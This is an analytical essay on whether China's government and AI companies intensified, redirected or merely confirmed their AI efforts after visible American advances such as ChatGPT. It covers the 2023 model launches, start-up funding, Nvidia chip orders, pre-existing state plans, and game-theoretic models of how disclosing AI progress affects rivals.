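# How China's government and AI companies have responded to visible American AI advances

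## Who acts in Chinese AI, and what would count as a response

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence systems, and people in each country watch what the other releases. American companies have usually shown the striking thing first. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. A year later China had more than 100 large language models, Che, in *OpenAI's ChatGPT took the AI world by storm a year ago*, reported. (A large language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language, and ChatGPT runs on one.)

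Observers disagree about whether visible American advances caused the Chinese actions that followed them. Some think ChatGPT and its successors set off a Chinese surge. Others think China had already chosen this course, or that American chip restrictions and China's own economic trouble mattered more. Still others think China is not racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the full range of mental work), though American behaviour could provoke it into doing so. The dispute matters in practice because American laboratories must decide how much of their progress to announce.

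ChatGPT wrote essays, recipes and computer code in reply to typed requests, in Chinese as well as English. OpenAI did not let people in mainland China sign up for it. The Chinese authorities had not blocked it as of February 2023, according to *ChatGPT frenzy sweeps China as firms scramble for home grown options*, a Reuters report in Deccan Herald. Some people got in anyway with foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location, or through accounts on the messaging app WeChat that passed questions on to OpenAI's models. Feng found that several of those accounts later stopped working.

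### The Party, the ministries and the companies

The State Council, a cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, formally runs China's government, but political power lies with the Communist Party, and at its top with the Politburo, about two dozen leaders under Xi Jinping. The Politburo sets direction and seldom deals in detail. It regularly holds study sessions, where an expert lectures the leaders on a subject they want the system to take seriously. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* reported that AI was the subject in 2018 and again in April 2025, when Zheng Nanning, an engineer who has worked on AI since the 1980s, gave the lecture.

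The State Council issues the big development plans, and bodies one level down issue almost all the binding rules. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan sorts these bodies by function and warns that outsiders can see little of their fights over jurisdiction. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the regulator. It wrote the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, and it makes companies register their models and test them before launch. It has mostly focused on politically forbidden content, but in the past two years or so its subordinate bodies have also taken up AI-enabled cyberattacks and the loss of human control.

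The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and has great power over funding. Sheehan writes that after ChatGPT's debut, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, though the assignment was never announced and its effectiveness remains unclear. The NDRC also leads AI Plus, the campaign to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. Its officials said in November 2026 that they would deepen the campaign during the 2026–30 five-year plan, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). Very roughly, the CAC puts more weight on control and the NDRC on growth, so the balance between them is a clue to what the leadership wants.

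Two other ministries are often important. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the implementation of the 2017 national AI plan and now advises the top leadership on science through a Party commission. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees industrial uses of AI and does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules. All four agencies had worked on AI before 2022. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists a three-year AI plan that they issued together in May 2016.

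Provinces and cities have their own money and ambitions. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says they compete with one another by building research parks and offering subsidies. Liaoning, a province of heavy industry, responded to AI Plus by setting a target of a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027. Local officials take up such projects partly to attract investment and to look competent to their superiors, so a burst of local activity may be a response to a signal from Beijing and only indirectly, if at all, to an American advance.

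Private companies build most of the models. The large internet firms, including Baidu (search), Alibaba (online shopping and cloud computing), Tencent (WeChat) and ByteDance (TikTok), have revenue, customers and chips. Start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax depend more on their backers; DeepSeek belongs to a hedge fund. A company can change course in weeks, while a ministry needs months and five-year plans follow a fixed schedule. But the state can license, fund, fine and restrict all of these companies. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, some of its staff reportedly surrendered their passports, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

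"China responded" can therefore mean that Baidu hired engineers, that Liaoning announced a target, or that the Politburo changed its mind. Evidence that one of these happened is weak evidence that another did.

### Three possible answers

Suppose a Chinese company spent 10 billion yuan on AI last year, its AI budget has grown by a fifth annually, and a tenth of that budget goes to language models. An American laboratory then shows a startling language model. If the company spends 12 billion yuan the next year, in line with the trend, and divides it as planned, while its chief executive mentions the American model in every speech, this is *confirmation*, in which people cite a foreign advance to support plans that would have gone ahead anyway. If it spends the same 12 billion but moves half of it from facial recognition to language models, this is *redirection*, a shift of existing effort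 without a larger total. *Intensification* requires a larger total than earlier trends would have produced, such as 16 billion yuan, with the American model as the reason for the extra 4 billion. The increase could also be in chips, people or political priority.

Each answer predicts something different about the record.

| | Budgets | Timing | Official language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensification | The total rises above its earlier trend | A break follows the advance, after the delay needed to raise money, buy chips and hire | AI climbs in rank against other goals; leaders set new targets or bring old ones forward |
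| Redirection | The total keeps to its trend while the shares move | Fast, since managers can reassign people and chips they already have | The topic changes, for instance from vision systems to large models, at the same level of priority |
| Confirmation | Total and shares both follow earlier plans | Decisions fall on dates that the planning calendar had already fixed | Old phrases and targets return with a foreign example attached |

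In practice, these signs can be hard to tell apart. The United States imposed export controls on advanced chips less than eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared, so a sudden change in spending in early 2023 could have more than one cause. The classification also depends on whether the unit is a company or the whole country. If Alibaba hires fifty researchers away from a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, Alibaba has intensified its effort, but the country has redirected existing researchers. Similarly, the Carnegie Endowment describes the government as steering its existing venture funds towards AI after 2017, so state venture funding for AI could grow without any increase in the overall total.

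Official language is the easiest evidence to find and probably the weakest. On 29 June 2026 a State Council meeting called for faster construction of "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters", according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026). Twelve weeks earlier the American company Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at finding software flaws to release generally. Xinhua's account names no American model, however, and the NDRC had been building out national computing infrastructure since before 2023, so the call for clusters fits intensification and confirmation equally well. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), an economic model of how one laboratory's public warnings affect another, sensibly recommends comparing the rival's actions with the schedules it already had and counting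 purely defensive steps separately.

### Four ways an advance can act on a rival

An advance can show other researchers that something is possible, which makes them more willing to attempt it even if they learn nothing about the method. Ding cites OpenAI's own report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a well-known mathematical question about the flow of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes the same effect between states, using a game-theoretic model in which certainty that superintelligence can be built encourages racing, while moderate doubt widens the range of cases in which a pause is rational.

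Visible advances differ in how much they reveal about how to reproduce them. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and its Chinese counterparts, and anybody could build from the paper. Developers can also learn from a product through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Chinese developers could get outputs directly from OpenAI until July 2024, when the company cut off their programming access, as GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* reported. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it published test scores but withheld the details of flaws that nobody had yet repaired.

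Chinese internet firms could also learn from demand for ChatGPT that a market existed, though not how to build the product. In early 2023, dozens of unofficial ChatGPT bots appeared on WeChat, and at least one charged 9.99 yuan for twenty questions. Will Duan, founder of the Shenzhen company Proximai, told Reuters that a Chinese alternative would be welcome because it could better comply with local regulations.

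Finally, an advance can look like a threat. Mythos found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, much of which also runs in China. A government that sees this may want its own comparable model, but it may also patch its systems, restrict what leaves the country or open talks.

American advances affect different Chinese actors through different channels. Demand affects Baidu long before it affects the Politburo, while a security threat may reach the Politburo first. The evidence of a response also varies by channel. For example, a published method can make imitation cheaper, so Chinese models can improve with no rise in spending.

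### Progress, and the fact that others see it

American progress would affect China even if nobody there knew about it. An American laboratory that used a secret model to speed up its own research would later sell better products abroad and could supply the American military with better tools. If Chinese companies and officials learn of the model, they can also revise their plans.

The two effects are easy to confuse, but only the second matters for disclosure. A laboratory deciding whether to publish a result already has the result, so the decision affects what others know. To find out whether disclosure fuels a race, one has to compare a world in which China sees the progress with one in which the same progress happens but China does not see it.

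Ding's model makes exactly this comparison. One laboratory finds evidence that its system is dangerous and can warn the public or keep quiet. A rival sees the warning, but must guess whether the sender is also ahead in research. Accelerating is worth *v*<sub>H</sub> to the rival if the sender is ahead and *v*<sub>L</sub> if not; it costs *c*, and the confirmed danger adds a further risk cost *h*. The rival gains from accelerating when its confidence that the sender is ahead exceeds

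*u* = (*c* + *h* − *v*<sub>L</sub>) / (*v*<sub>H</sub> − *v*<sub>L</sub>).

With Ding's illustrative numbers (*v*<sub>H</sub> = 10, *v*<sub>L</sub> = 0, *c* = *h* = 3), that threshold is 60 per cent. Of laboratories with a dangerous finding, 70 per cent are ahead, so a randomly chosen finding would lead the rival to accelerate. But laboratories that are ahead lose more when a rival accelerates, so they stay silent more often. In one version they report 18 per cent of their findings, against 28 per cent for the rest. The rival allows for this, so after a warning its confidence that the laboratory is ahead drops to exactly 60 per cent, and it accelerates about 61 per cent of the time. After silence it keeps to its planned pace, however far ahead the silent laboratory is.

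The model applies only partly to China. The rival in the model has spare resources to speed up, which a company short of chips may not have. The rival also believes it can still catch up. Ding notes that if the lead looked insurmountable, news of progress would discourage investment.

It is also unclear how long secrecy would keep China from learning about American advances. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo writes that he used to think announcing AGI milestones would make rivals race harder. He now expects them to race about as hard as they can regardless, and the Chinese leadership to find out anyway. He gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which he says was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The argument seems strongest for large facts, such as the existence of a powerful model, and weaker for details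 that point competitors towards the right line of research or help them raise money. Without an announcement, China would probably learn those details later and less exactly.

Delaying publication can also do harm. In the model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a lag. A longer lag makes it more tempting to break an agreement to go slowly, because the firm that breaks it can build a bigger lead before anyone reacts. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that public knowledge of capabilities improves welfare when being ahead does less to determine who wins, so a laboratory cannot decide from theory alone whether to publish.

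CSET's *When AI Builds AI* argues for better access to indicators of how far AI has automated AI research, because existing evidence is too thin to detect or rule out a runaway acceleration. That transparency has a drawback if Chinese actors intensify their AI efforts whenever they see such indicators. The drawback is much smaller if they only redirect those efforts or confirm existing plans. ChatGPT is a difficult test case because the progress and its visibility reached China at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

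### Main events, 2016 to December 2026

- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol.
- May 2016: Four Chinese agencies issue a three-year AI plan.
- July 2017: The State Council publishes its New Generation AI Development Plan.
- October 2018: The Politburo holds a study session on AI.
- June 2020: OpenAI opens access to GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT.
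- November 2020: Chinese regulators halt Ant Group's share listing as a crackdown on technology companies begins.
- Mid-2021: The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presents WuDao, a very large language model.
- March 2022: The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms take effect.
- 7 October 2022: The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
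- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Baidu opens its Ernie Bot to invited users.
- April 2023: The CAC publishes strict draft rules for generative AI.
- July 2023: The CAC, the NDRC and five other agencies issue a softer final version; Liang Wenfeng founds DeepSeek.
- March 2024: Premier Li Qiang launches AI Plus.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold talks on AI in Geneva.
- July 2024: OpenAI cuts off developers in China.
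- September 2024: OpenAI previews o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model that anyone may download.
- April 2025: The Politburo holds its second study session on AI.
- August 2025: The State Council issues a detailed AI Plus plan with targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035.
- December 2025: President Trump says that Nvidia may sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.
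- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts access to it.
- 24 April 2026: DeepSeek previews V4, which it has adapted to Huawei's chips.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet, and the two governments agree to start a dialogue on AI.
- June 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the Mythos class, for general use.
- 29 June 2026: The State Council calls for very large computing clusters.
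- 17 July 2026: The NDRC and other departments publish a plan for international AI cooperation, Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) reports.
- 16 October 2026: Beijing proposes export bans or limits on 23 AI technologies, according to Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.
- November 2026: The US Commerce Department issues a rule on remote access to American AI computing.
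- Early December 2026: Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testifies in Congress about restricted chips in China, as *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) recounts.

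## The view that ChatGPT set off a surge among Chinese companies

China's large internet companies Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had once paid readily for long-term AI research, but in the years just before ChatGPT they were cutting back in favor of more profitable work, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Tech Monitor in early 2023. By that autumn, all three had launched new language models and had reportedly ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Many people in the industry credit ChatGPT with this change, citing what the companies did in 2023 and the reasons their executives gave.

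### The launches of 2023

Baidu was the first Chinese company to respond to ChatGPT. *Baidu to embed ChatGPT-like service into its search engine* (Dong, 2023) reports that a staff member told the Chinese outlet Caijing the chatbot project began in December 2022, and that the bot was still obviously worse than ChatGPT at the end of January. On 7 February the company promised a public launch in March. Its Hong Kong shares rose more than 15 per cent that morning, according to *Baidu plans to launch ChatGPT-style bot ERNIE in March* (Global Times, 2023).

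Other companies hurried to announce plans. *Chinese tech companies race to cash in on ChatGPT fever* reports that Alibaba had a prototype for its office app DingTalk, the online retailer JD.com planned a service called ChatJD, and the games company NetEase wanted a chatbot in one of its games. Zhang (2023) wrote in *China's ChatGPT Fever* that by 21 February every major Chinese technology company was working on a chatbot. A co-founder of the delivery company Meituan had come out of retirement to build a Chinese OpenAI, and the city of Beijing had promised to support models comparable to ChatGPT.

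Before its launch, Baidu's bot, Ernie, was failing at some basic functions. Hundreds of people worked on it around the clock, and Baidu asked other teams to lend staff and chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Baidu Scrambles To Ready China's First ChatGPT Equivalent Ahead of Launch*. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, presented Ernie Bot on 16 March, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. He played a recorded video instead of a live demonstration, and Baidu's shares fell 10 per cent before recovering, Semafor reported. A fund manager quoted in Fortune (2023) complained that "so far it's all just PowerPoints".

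Alibaba introduced its Tongyi Qianwen models, now better known as Qwen, in April. In July, Huawei released a model for industries such as mining, and JD.com released one for retail and logistics. ByteDance launched its chatbot Doubao in August (Fortune, 2024), and Tencent released its Hunyuan model in September (Sixth Tone, *China's Top AI Trends in 2023*). China's new AI rules delayed some public releases. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone only at the end of August, after regulators approved a first batch of eight models. People in China came to call this period the "hundred-model war".

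### How many models there were

In the most useful count, research institutes under the Ministry of Science and Technology found 79 Chinese large language models released between 2020 and late May 2023. Li and Baptista's *China launched 79 AI large language models since 2020* gives the figures for each year. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Practical Applications of Large AI Models Launched in Beijing*, the count covered models with more than one billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

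| Models released | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 11 |
| 2021 | 30 | 30 |
| 2022 | 28 | 37 |
| 2023, to late May | 19 | 18 |

Chinese organisations had released 60 models by the end of 2022, which suggests that the Chinese industry did not begin with ChatGPT. The number released each year had stopped growing, but at the pace of early 2023, China would have released about 45 models that year, 50% more than in either 2021 or 2022.

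A later count shows a much steeper rise. BIIA's *China Year in Review* (2023) reports that the consultancy CCID found 130 models from Chinese companies, universities and research institutes between 2019 and July 2023, 64 of them from January to July 2023. That leaves 66 from before 2023, close to the institutes' 60. If CCID and the institutes used similar rules, roughly 45 models appeared in June and July 2023 alone. Most of the 2023 models would then have come six to eight months after ChatGPT, a plausible delay for teams that started work over the winter. CCID also put China's share of the models launched worldwide from January to July at 67 per cent, so the rise was not simply a global one.

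The best-known figure for the surge, 238 models, is also the least reliable. *Chinese tech companies' frenzy over AI large language models* (Deng, 2023) reports that Robin Li told a Shenzhen forum in November 2023 that China had launched 238 models by October, up from 79 in June. ThePrint noted that Li took the number from a third-party report, while Xinhua's *AI-driven large models showcase great application potential* (2024) attributed it to official data. The 79 included only models with more than one billion parameters. It is unclear whether the 238 did, so some of the apparent tripling in four months may come from a change in what people counted.

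### The founders and their money

Several well-known people started language-model companies that spring. Yang Zhilin, an AI researcher then running a smaller start-up, founded Moonshot on 1 March. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had worked at Microsoft, founded 01.AI the same month. Wang Xiaochuan, the creator of the search engine Sogou, founded Baichuan on 10 April. On 11 April the hedge fund High-Flyer announced a large-model project, which became DeepSeek. The fund's founder gave a first public interview about the project in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023).

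Yang has given the most detailed account of why the companies appeared when they did, in an interview with the journalist Zhang Xiaojun, translated in *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin* (2024). A company of this kind needed capital and talented people, and both were hard to get before ChatGPT. "ChatGPT stimulated these variables, completing all the factors of production," Yang said. Some investors doubted at first, then were shocked, and finally believed. Yang thought a founder who asked for money in December or January would have been too early, and one who waited until April too late, so "the real window was only one month". Yang had calculated that Moonshot would need at least $100 million within a few months, and told few people because nobody would have thought it possible.

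Moonshot raised nearly 2 billion yuan in two rounds during 2023. Baichuan began with $50 million and raised $300 million in October from investors that included Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. 01.AI was worth more than $1 billion by November. According to Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026), five investors in Yang's previous company, Recurrent AI, went to arbitration, alleging that the fundraising for Moonshot began before they had agreed to it.

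The enthusiasm was uneven, however. BIIA reported that investors' interest fell later in 2023 because general-purpose models earned so little. The China president of Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, said in July that the company had not bought any generative AI stocks on the mainland. Fortune (2024) reported that Kai-Fu Lee was still arguing in May 2024 that China needed its own ChatGPT to speed up "interest, adoption and investment". Lee was launching a product at the time, but the remark suggests that ChatGPT had excited model builders more than their potential customers.

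### The rush for Nvidia chips

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for 100,000 A800 processors due that year, and the other $4 billion was for processors due in 2024. The A800 was a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export controls.

These orders for $5 billion of processors look like some of the best evidence for a real surge, because they required more than relabelling old products as chatbots. They are hard to interpret, though. The companies were building language models after ChatGPT's success, but fear of new American restrictions also drove the buying, according to the summary of the report in JW Insights. A company that expects to lose its supplier will buy early even if its plans have not changed. *Baidu CEO warns businesses could be wasting resources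 racing to GenAI* (Nunwick, 2023) says that 01.AI reported stockpiling more than a year's supply for this reason.

Nvidia gave a third explanation when it told Yicai that internet companies spend billions on data centres every year and often order many months ahead (Qian, 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*). TechPowerUp repeated a trade publication's claim that ByteDance alone had ordered $1 billion of Nvidia hardware by mid-2023, as much as all Chinese technology companies had spent on similar products in 2022. If that is right, ordinary replacement of equipment cannot explain the orders, but the claim is third-hand. Some orders may also never have been filled. Washington tightened its export rules in October, and Nvidia's shares fell on a report that $5 billion of Chinese orders might be cancelled.

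### The causal argument

The argument that ChatGPT caused all this can be set out as follows.

1. **Timing.** Chinese companies started or sped up language-model projects soon after ChatGPT appeared, and faster than the record of earlier years would have led one to expect.
2. **Form.** Many of the products they built copied ChatGPT.
3. **Testimony.** The people in charge named ChatGPT as a reason.
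4. **No rival cause.** No other event of that winter explains the timing, the form and the testimony as well.
5. **Conclusion.** Without ChatGPT, these companies would have made a smaller effort, or made it later.

The timing supports this view but doesn't prove it. Baidu's December start, Yang's one-month window and the summer jump in CCID's count all fit. Several other explanations would also fit, because China abandoned its zero-Covid policy in December 2022 and companies were still adjusting to the chip controls of October.

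The copying is better evidence, because the end of lockdowns might have freed up money for AI but would not explain why companies spent it on chatbots. ChatJD took half its name from OpenAI's product, and Robin Li introduced Ernie Bot as close to ChatGPT. Rui Ma, an investor who follows Chinese technology, told Tech Monitor that start-up owners felt vaguely embarrassed, because they had thought they were ahead of Silicon Valley and had the engineers and published research they needed, but nobody had had the vision to build such a product. ChatGPT gave them the idea and proved that the public wanted it. The copying was far from universal, however, and Huawei's mining model, for example, owes little to ChatGPT.

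Some executives' statements are better evidence than others. Baidu's shares jumped when it called ChatGPT a "milestone and watershed" in February 2023, so the company had good reason to say so whatever it believed. Liang Rubo, ByteDance's chief executive, had no such reason to tell staff in January 2024 that the company was not sensitive enough to new technology. Liang said GPT first came up in ByteDance's half-yearly technology review in 2023, five years after OpenAI had released the first version, as Ye reported in *TikTok owner ByteDance's chief warns against mediocrity as AI disrupts*. The admission was embarrassing, and it describes a change inside one of China's richest technology companies after ChatGPT's release. It is probably the best single piece of evidence for the view.

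OpenAI's absence from mainland China also supports the argument. ChatGPT took few customers there from Baidu or Alibaba, so American progress would have done the two companies little immediate harm at home if nobody in China had noticed it. They, their investors and their engineers responded mainly to seeing ChatGPT.

The evidence is strong that the surge would have come later without ChatGPT, but mixed on whether it would have been smaller, partly because other American companies would soon have shown similar products. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, and Baidu said the next day that it might begin testing early "to keep up with Google and Microsoft's pace". Google and Microsoft were reacting to ChatGPT, but they had language models of their own, and some version of this competition would probably have reached Beijing within a year or two anyway.

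### What changed at Baidu

Baidu fits this view least well because it had worked on language models for years before ChatGPT. On a February 2023 investor call, transcribed in Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative*, Robin Li said the company had launched the first Ernie in March 2019 and later scaled it up to more than 100 billion parameters. Baidu released PLATO-XL, a large conversational model, in September 2021, according to Chinese press reports translated in Zhang's *Countdown to ERNIE* (2023). Dong noted that Baidu had spent about a fifth of its revenue on research for years.

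Baidu knew before ChatGPT that language models were worth building and could hold a conversation. But a popular Chinese technology blogger argued that it had made chat a low priority, noting that the Ernie application open to the public was a drawing program. The blogger inferred that Baidu spent the weeks before the March launch rapidly training Ernie to converse. That inference is shaky, given Baidu's earlier PLATO-XL dialogue model, but it fits the Wall Street Journal's report that the project borrowed staff and chips.

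It is also unclear when the project started. Unnamed insiders told Global Times that work on the bot could have begun in September 2022, when Robin Li spoke of a change of direction in AI. That date is a guess based on a speech, and the staff member who told Caijing that work began in December seems more reliable. But if September is right, ChatGPT only sped up a product that was already in development.

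On either date, ChatGPT changed Baidu's deadline and its allocation of people and chips. At the launch, Robin Li said that Ernie Bot was not perfect, but that demand was growing and "our partners have been hurrying us", Digitimes reported. He also denied that the bot represented a Chinese confrontation with the United States. Baidu had a commercial reason to hurry as well. Many of its newer businesses were struggling, and Li was betting future growth on an answer to ChatGPT, Pan reported in *Baidu founder Robin Li bets internet search giant's future*. Baidu redirected existing effort by moving engineers and processors between teams. It may also have increased its total effort, but the reports from early 2023 do not establish that.

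### Start-ups founded before and after

Zhipu and MiniMax were both operating before ChatGPT, so Chinese language-model start-ups did not need ChatGPT to exist. Liang Rubo told ByteDance's staff in a later speech that leading AI start-ups had been founded between 2018 and 2021, according to Yicai's *ByteDance's Slow AI Response Puts Chinese Internet Giant at a Disadvantage*.

There is better support for the more modest claim that ChatGPT brought in more founders and more money. Moonshot, 01.AI and Baichuan appeared within six weeks of one another, and Chinese investors later grouped them with Zhipu, MiniMax and the Shanghai company StepFun as the "six tigers". By early 2024 investors valued each of the six at more than $1 billion. ChatGPT may well have helped the older companies too, since it is easier to raise money for a language model once investors have used one.

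But the new companies drew on engineers already in the industry. Wang approached former subordinates from Sogou, and two of Moonshot's founders came from Recurrent AI. Yang recalled that before 2023 most people in the field were doing "traditional AI", and that in March and April many of them decided that general-purpose AI was "the only thing worth doing for the next ten years". Some of the capital came from companies with their own language models, such as Alibaba, which invested in at least five of the leading start-ups, according to MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*. Moonshot was plainly an addition, since it had not existed before, but much of the surge across China consisted of people and money moving from older kinds of AI and from other businesses.

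Yang's own case partly supports this view. Yang was already "looking for people to form a team" on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the release made other people willing to fund the effort.

### Rebranding and stock promotion

Some of the 2023 wave was not serious. Shares in Hanwang Technology, which sells e-books and tablets, climbed after it announced that its language software was getting close to ChatGPT. Tech Monitor reported that regulators demanded details of the software and asked the company to confirm that nobody had traded on inside information. Robin Li called the repeated building of foundation models "a huge waste of social resources" and said that companies and even cities were stocking up on chips to train their own from scratch. Baidu wanted other companies to build applications on Ernie, so Li had an interest in discouraging rivals. Still, his complaint implies that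 many of them were spending money on hardware.

Stock promotion explains some of the announcements in early 2023, but not the whole surge. Official approvals are better evidence than press releases, because a company had to put its model through a security review before offering it to the public. Regulators approved eight models in August 2023, and MERICS later put the total at 117. That is about half of the 238 models that Robin Li counted, although some of the rest were probably for internal or industrial use and never needed approval. In November 2023 the Beijing city government counted 122 teams building large models there, about half the national total, according to Finet (2023). That implies about 240 teams across China, so a few companies releasing many versions cannot account for Li's 238.

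A project that outlasts the hype is even harder to dismiss. Nobody appears to have traced what happened to all 238 models, but the better-known developers are easy to track.

| Developer | Before ChatGPT | First move after it | In 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Ernie, from 2019 | Ernie Bot, March 2023 | Reached Ernie 5.0 |
| Zhipu, now Z.ai | Already building models | Approved chatbot, 2023 | Reached GLM-5; listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 |
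| MiniMax | Already operating | Approved chatbot, 2023 | Pursued a Hong Kong listing |
| Moonshot | Founder researched language models | Founded March 2023 | Released Kimi K3 in July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Parent was a hedge fund | Project announced April 2023 | Previewed V4 in April 2026 |
| 01.AI | Founder was a venture capitalist | Founded March 2023 | Stopped training its own base models in March 2025 |
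| Baichuan | Founder had run a search company | Founded April 2023 | Turned to healthcare in March 2025 |

At least four of the seven were still releasing new general-purpose models in 2026. Baidu's model line was at version 5.0 when Campbell (2026) interviewed the company's founder for *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, a record for an open-weight model, according to Caixin Global. Moonshot's valuation rose to $50 billion during the year.

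01.AI and Baichuan, the two companies that pulled back, are also the ones whose founders seem most likely to have entered the field because of ChatGPT. Two cases are weak evidence, and competition from much richer rivals may also explain why they pulled back. But if the pattern is real, ChatGPT added less lasting effort than the 2023 wave suggests, because some of the most durable projects belonged to people who were already working on language models. DeepSeek is an exception, since it was a hedge fund's side project and outlasted most of the specialists.

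Other Chinese companies also began reacting to DeepSeek after its success in early 2025. Moonshot cut its advertising, abandoned a model called K1 and put its resources into the larger K2, while 01.AI began selling business services built on DeepSeek's models.

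## The view that China was already on this course

Baidu and Zhipu were building large language models well before ChatGPT, and both were still doing so in 2026. This does not surprise people who hold the continuity view, because the Chinese government had made AI a national priority in 2017, and by 2021 Chinese laboratories had trained models larger than GPT-3, ChatGPT's 2020 forerunner. They argue that both efforts would have continued whatever OpenAI released in November 2022, and that ChatGPT mainly gave Chinese executives and officials a famous example to cite in support of their existing plans.

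### Promises made between 2014 and 2018

In 2014 the government set up a national semiconductor fund, usually called the Big Fund, to bring together separate programmes for developing and making chips. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* puts the fund's first phase, which ran until 2019, at 139 billion yuan and its second at 204 billion. The money went to chip companies, much of it for manufacturing. Results were mixed, as the chipmaker Tsinghua Unigroup collapsed while SMIC became the country's most advanced maker of processors. Beijing wanted its own chip industry eight years before ChatGPT, but because phones, cars and weapons also need chips, the fund is only indirect evidence of a commitment to AI.

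The New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 is much more direct. The State Council sent it to every provincial government, every ministry and all institutions directly under the central government, with a cover notice instructing them to "please carefully implement" it (*A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, 2017). DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the plan's three sets of goals.

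| By | Standing in the world | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Ahead in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

These figures are targets for the size of an industry, not budgets, but they were still ambitious. Jeffrey Ding calculated in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) that the 2020 target alone required the core industry to grow tenfold in three years.

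Other bodies had to find most of the money. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the work because it had run earlier state research programmes and controlled most central research funding, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*. The city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the 2017 plan came out. The State Council left the choice of technology largely to companies, but its long list of research topics included "unsupervised learning", in which a system learns from unlabelled data, and computing models "with natural language understanding at the core". These topics are close to large language models, but the list also included swarm intelligence, brain-inspired computing and much else.

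Xi Jinping added his political support on 31 October 2018, when the Politburo held its first study session on AI. According to the official summary, Xi called AI a strategic technology, said that developing it faster would help China win the initiative in global technological competition, and told the leaders to keep its core technologies in Chinese hands. He promised the Party's attention but no specific funding. The lecturer was Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University who also directed Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research centre in Shenzhen.

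### Large models before ChatGPT

Within three years, Gao's laboratory had helped build two language models larger than GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. It worked with Huawei on one and Baidu on the other. Several other Chinese groups also built models on this scale. The sizes below are the developers' own figures.

| Model | Date | Builders | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-Alpha | April 2021 | Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory | 200 billion |
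| WuDao 2.0 | June 2021 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 1.75 trillion |
| M6 | June and November 2021 | Alibaba | 1 trillion, then 10 trillion |
| Ernie 3.0 | July 2021 | Baidu | 10 billion |
| Yuan 1.0 | Autumn 2021 | Inspur, a server maker | 246 billion |
| Ernie 3.0 Titan | Late 2021 | Baidu, Peng Cheng Laboratory | 260 billion |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | Tsinghua University, Zhipu | 130 billion |

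The trillion-parameter counts are misleading. WuDao 2.0 and the largest M6 models used a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network processes each word. Such a model can have ten times GPT-3's parameters but need far less than ten times the computation. Performance also depends on how much text a model learns from, which a parameter count doesn't measure.

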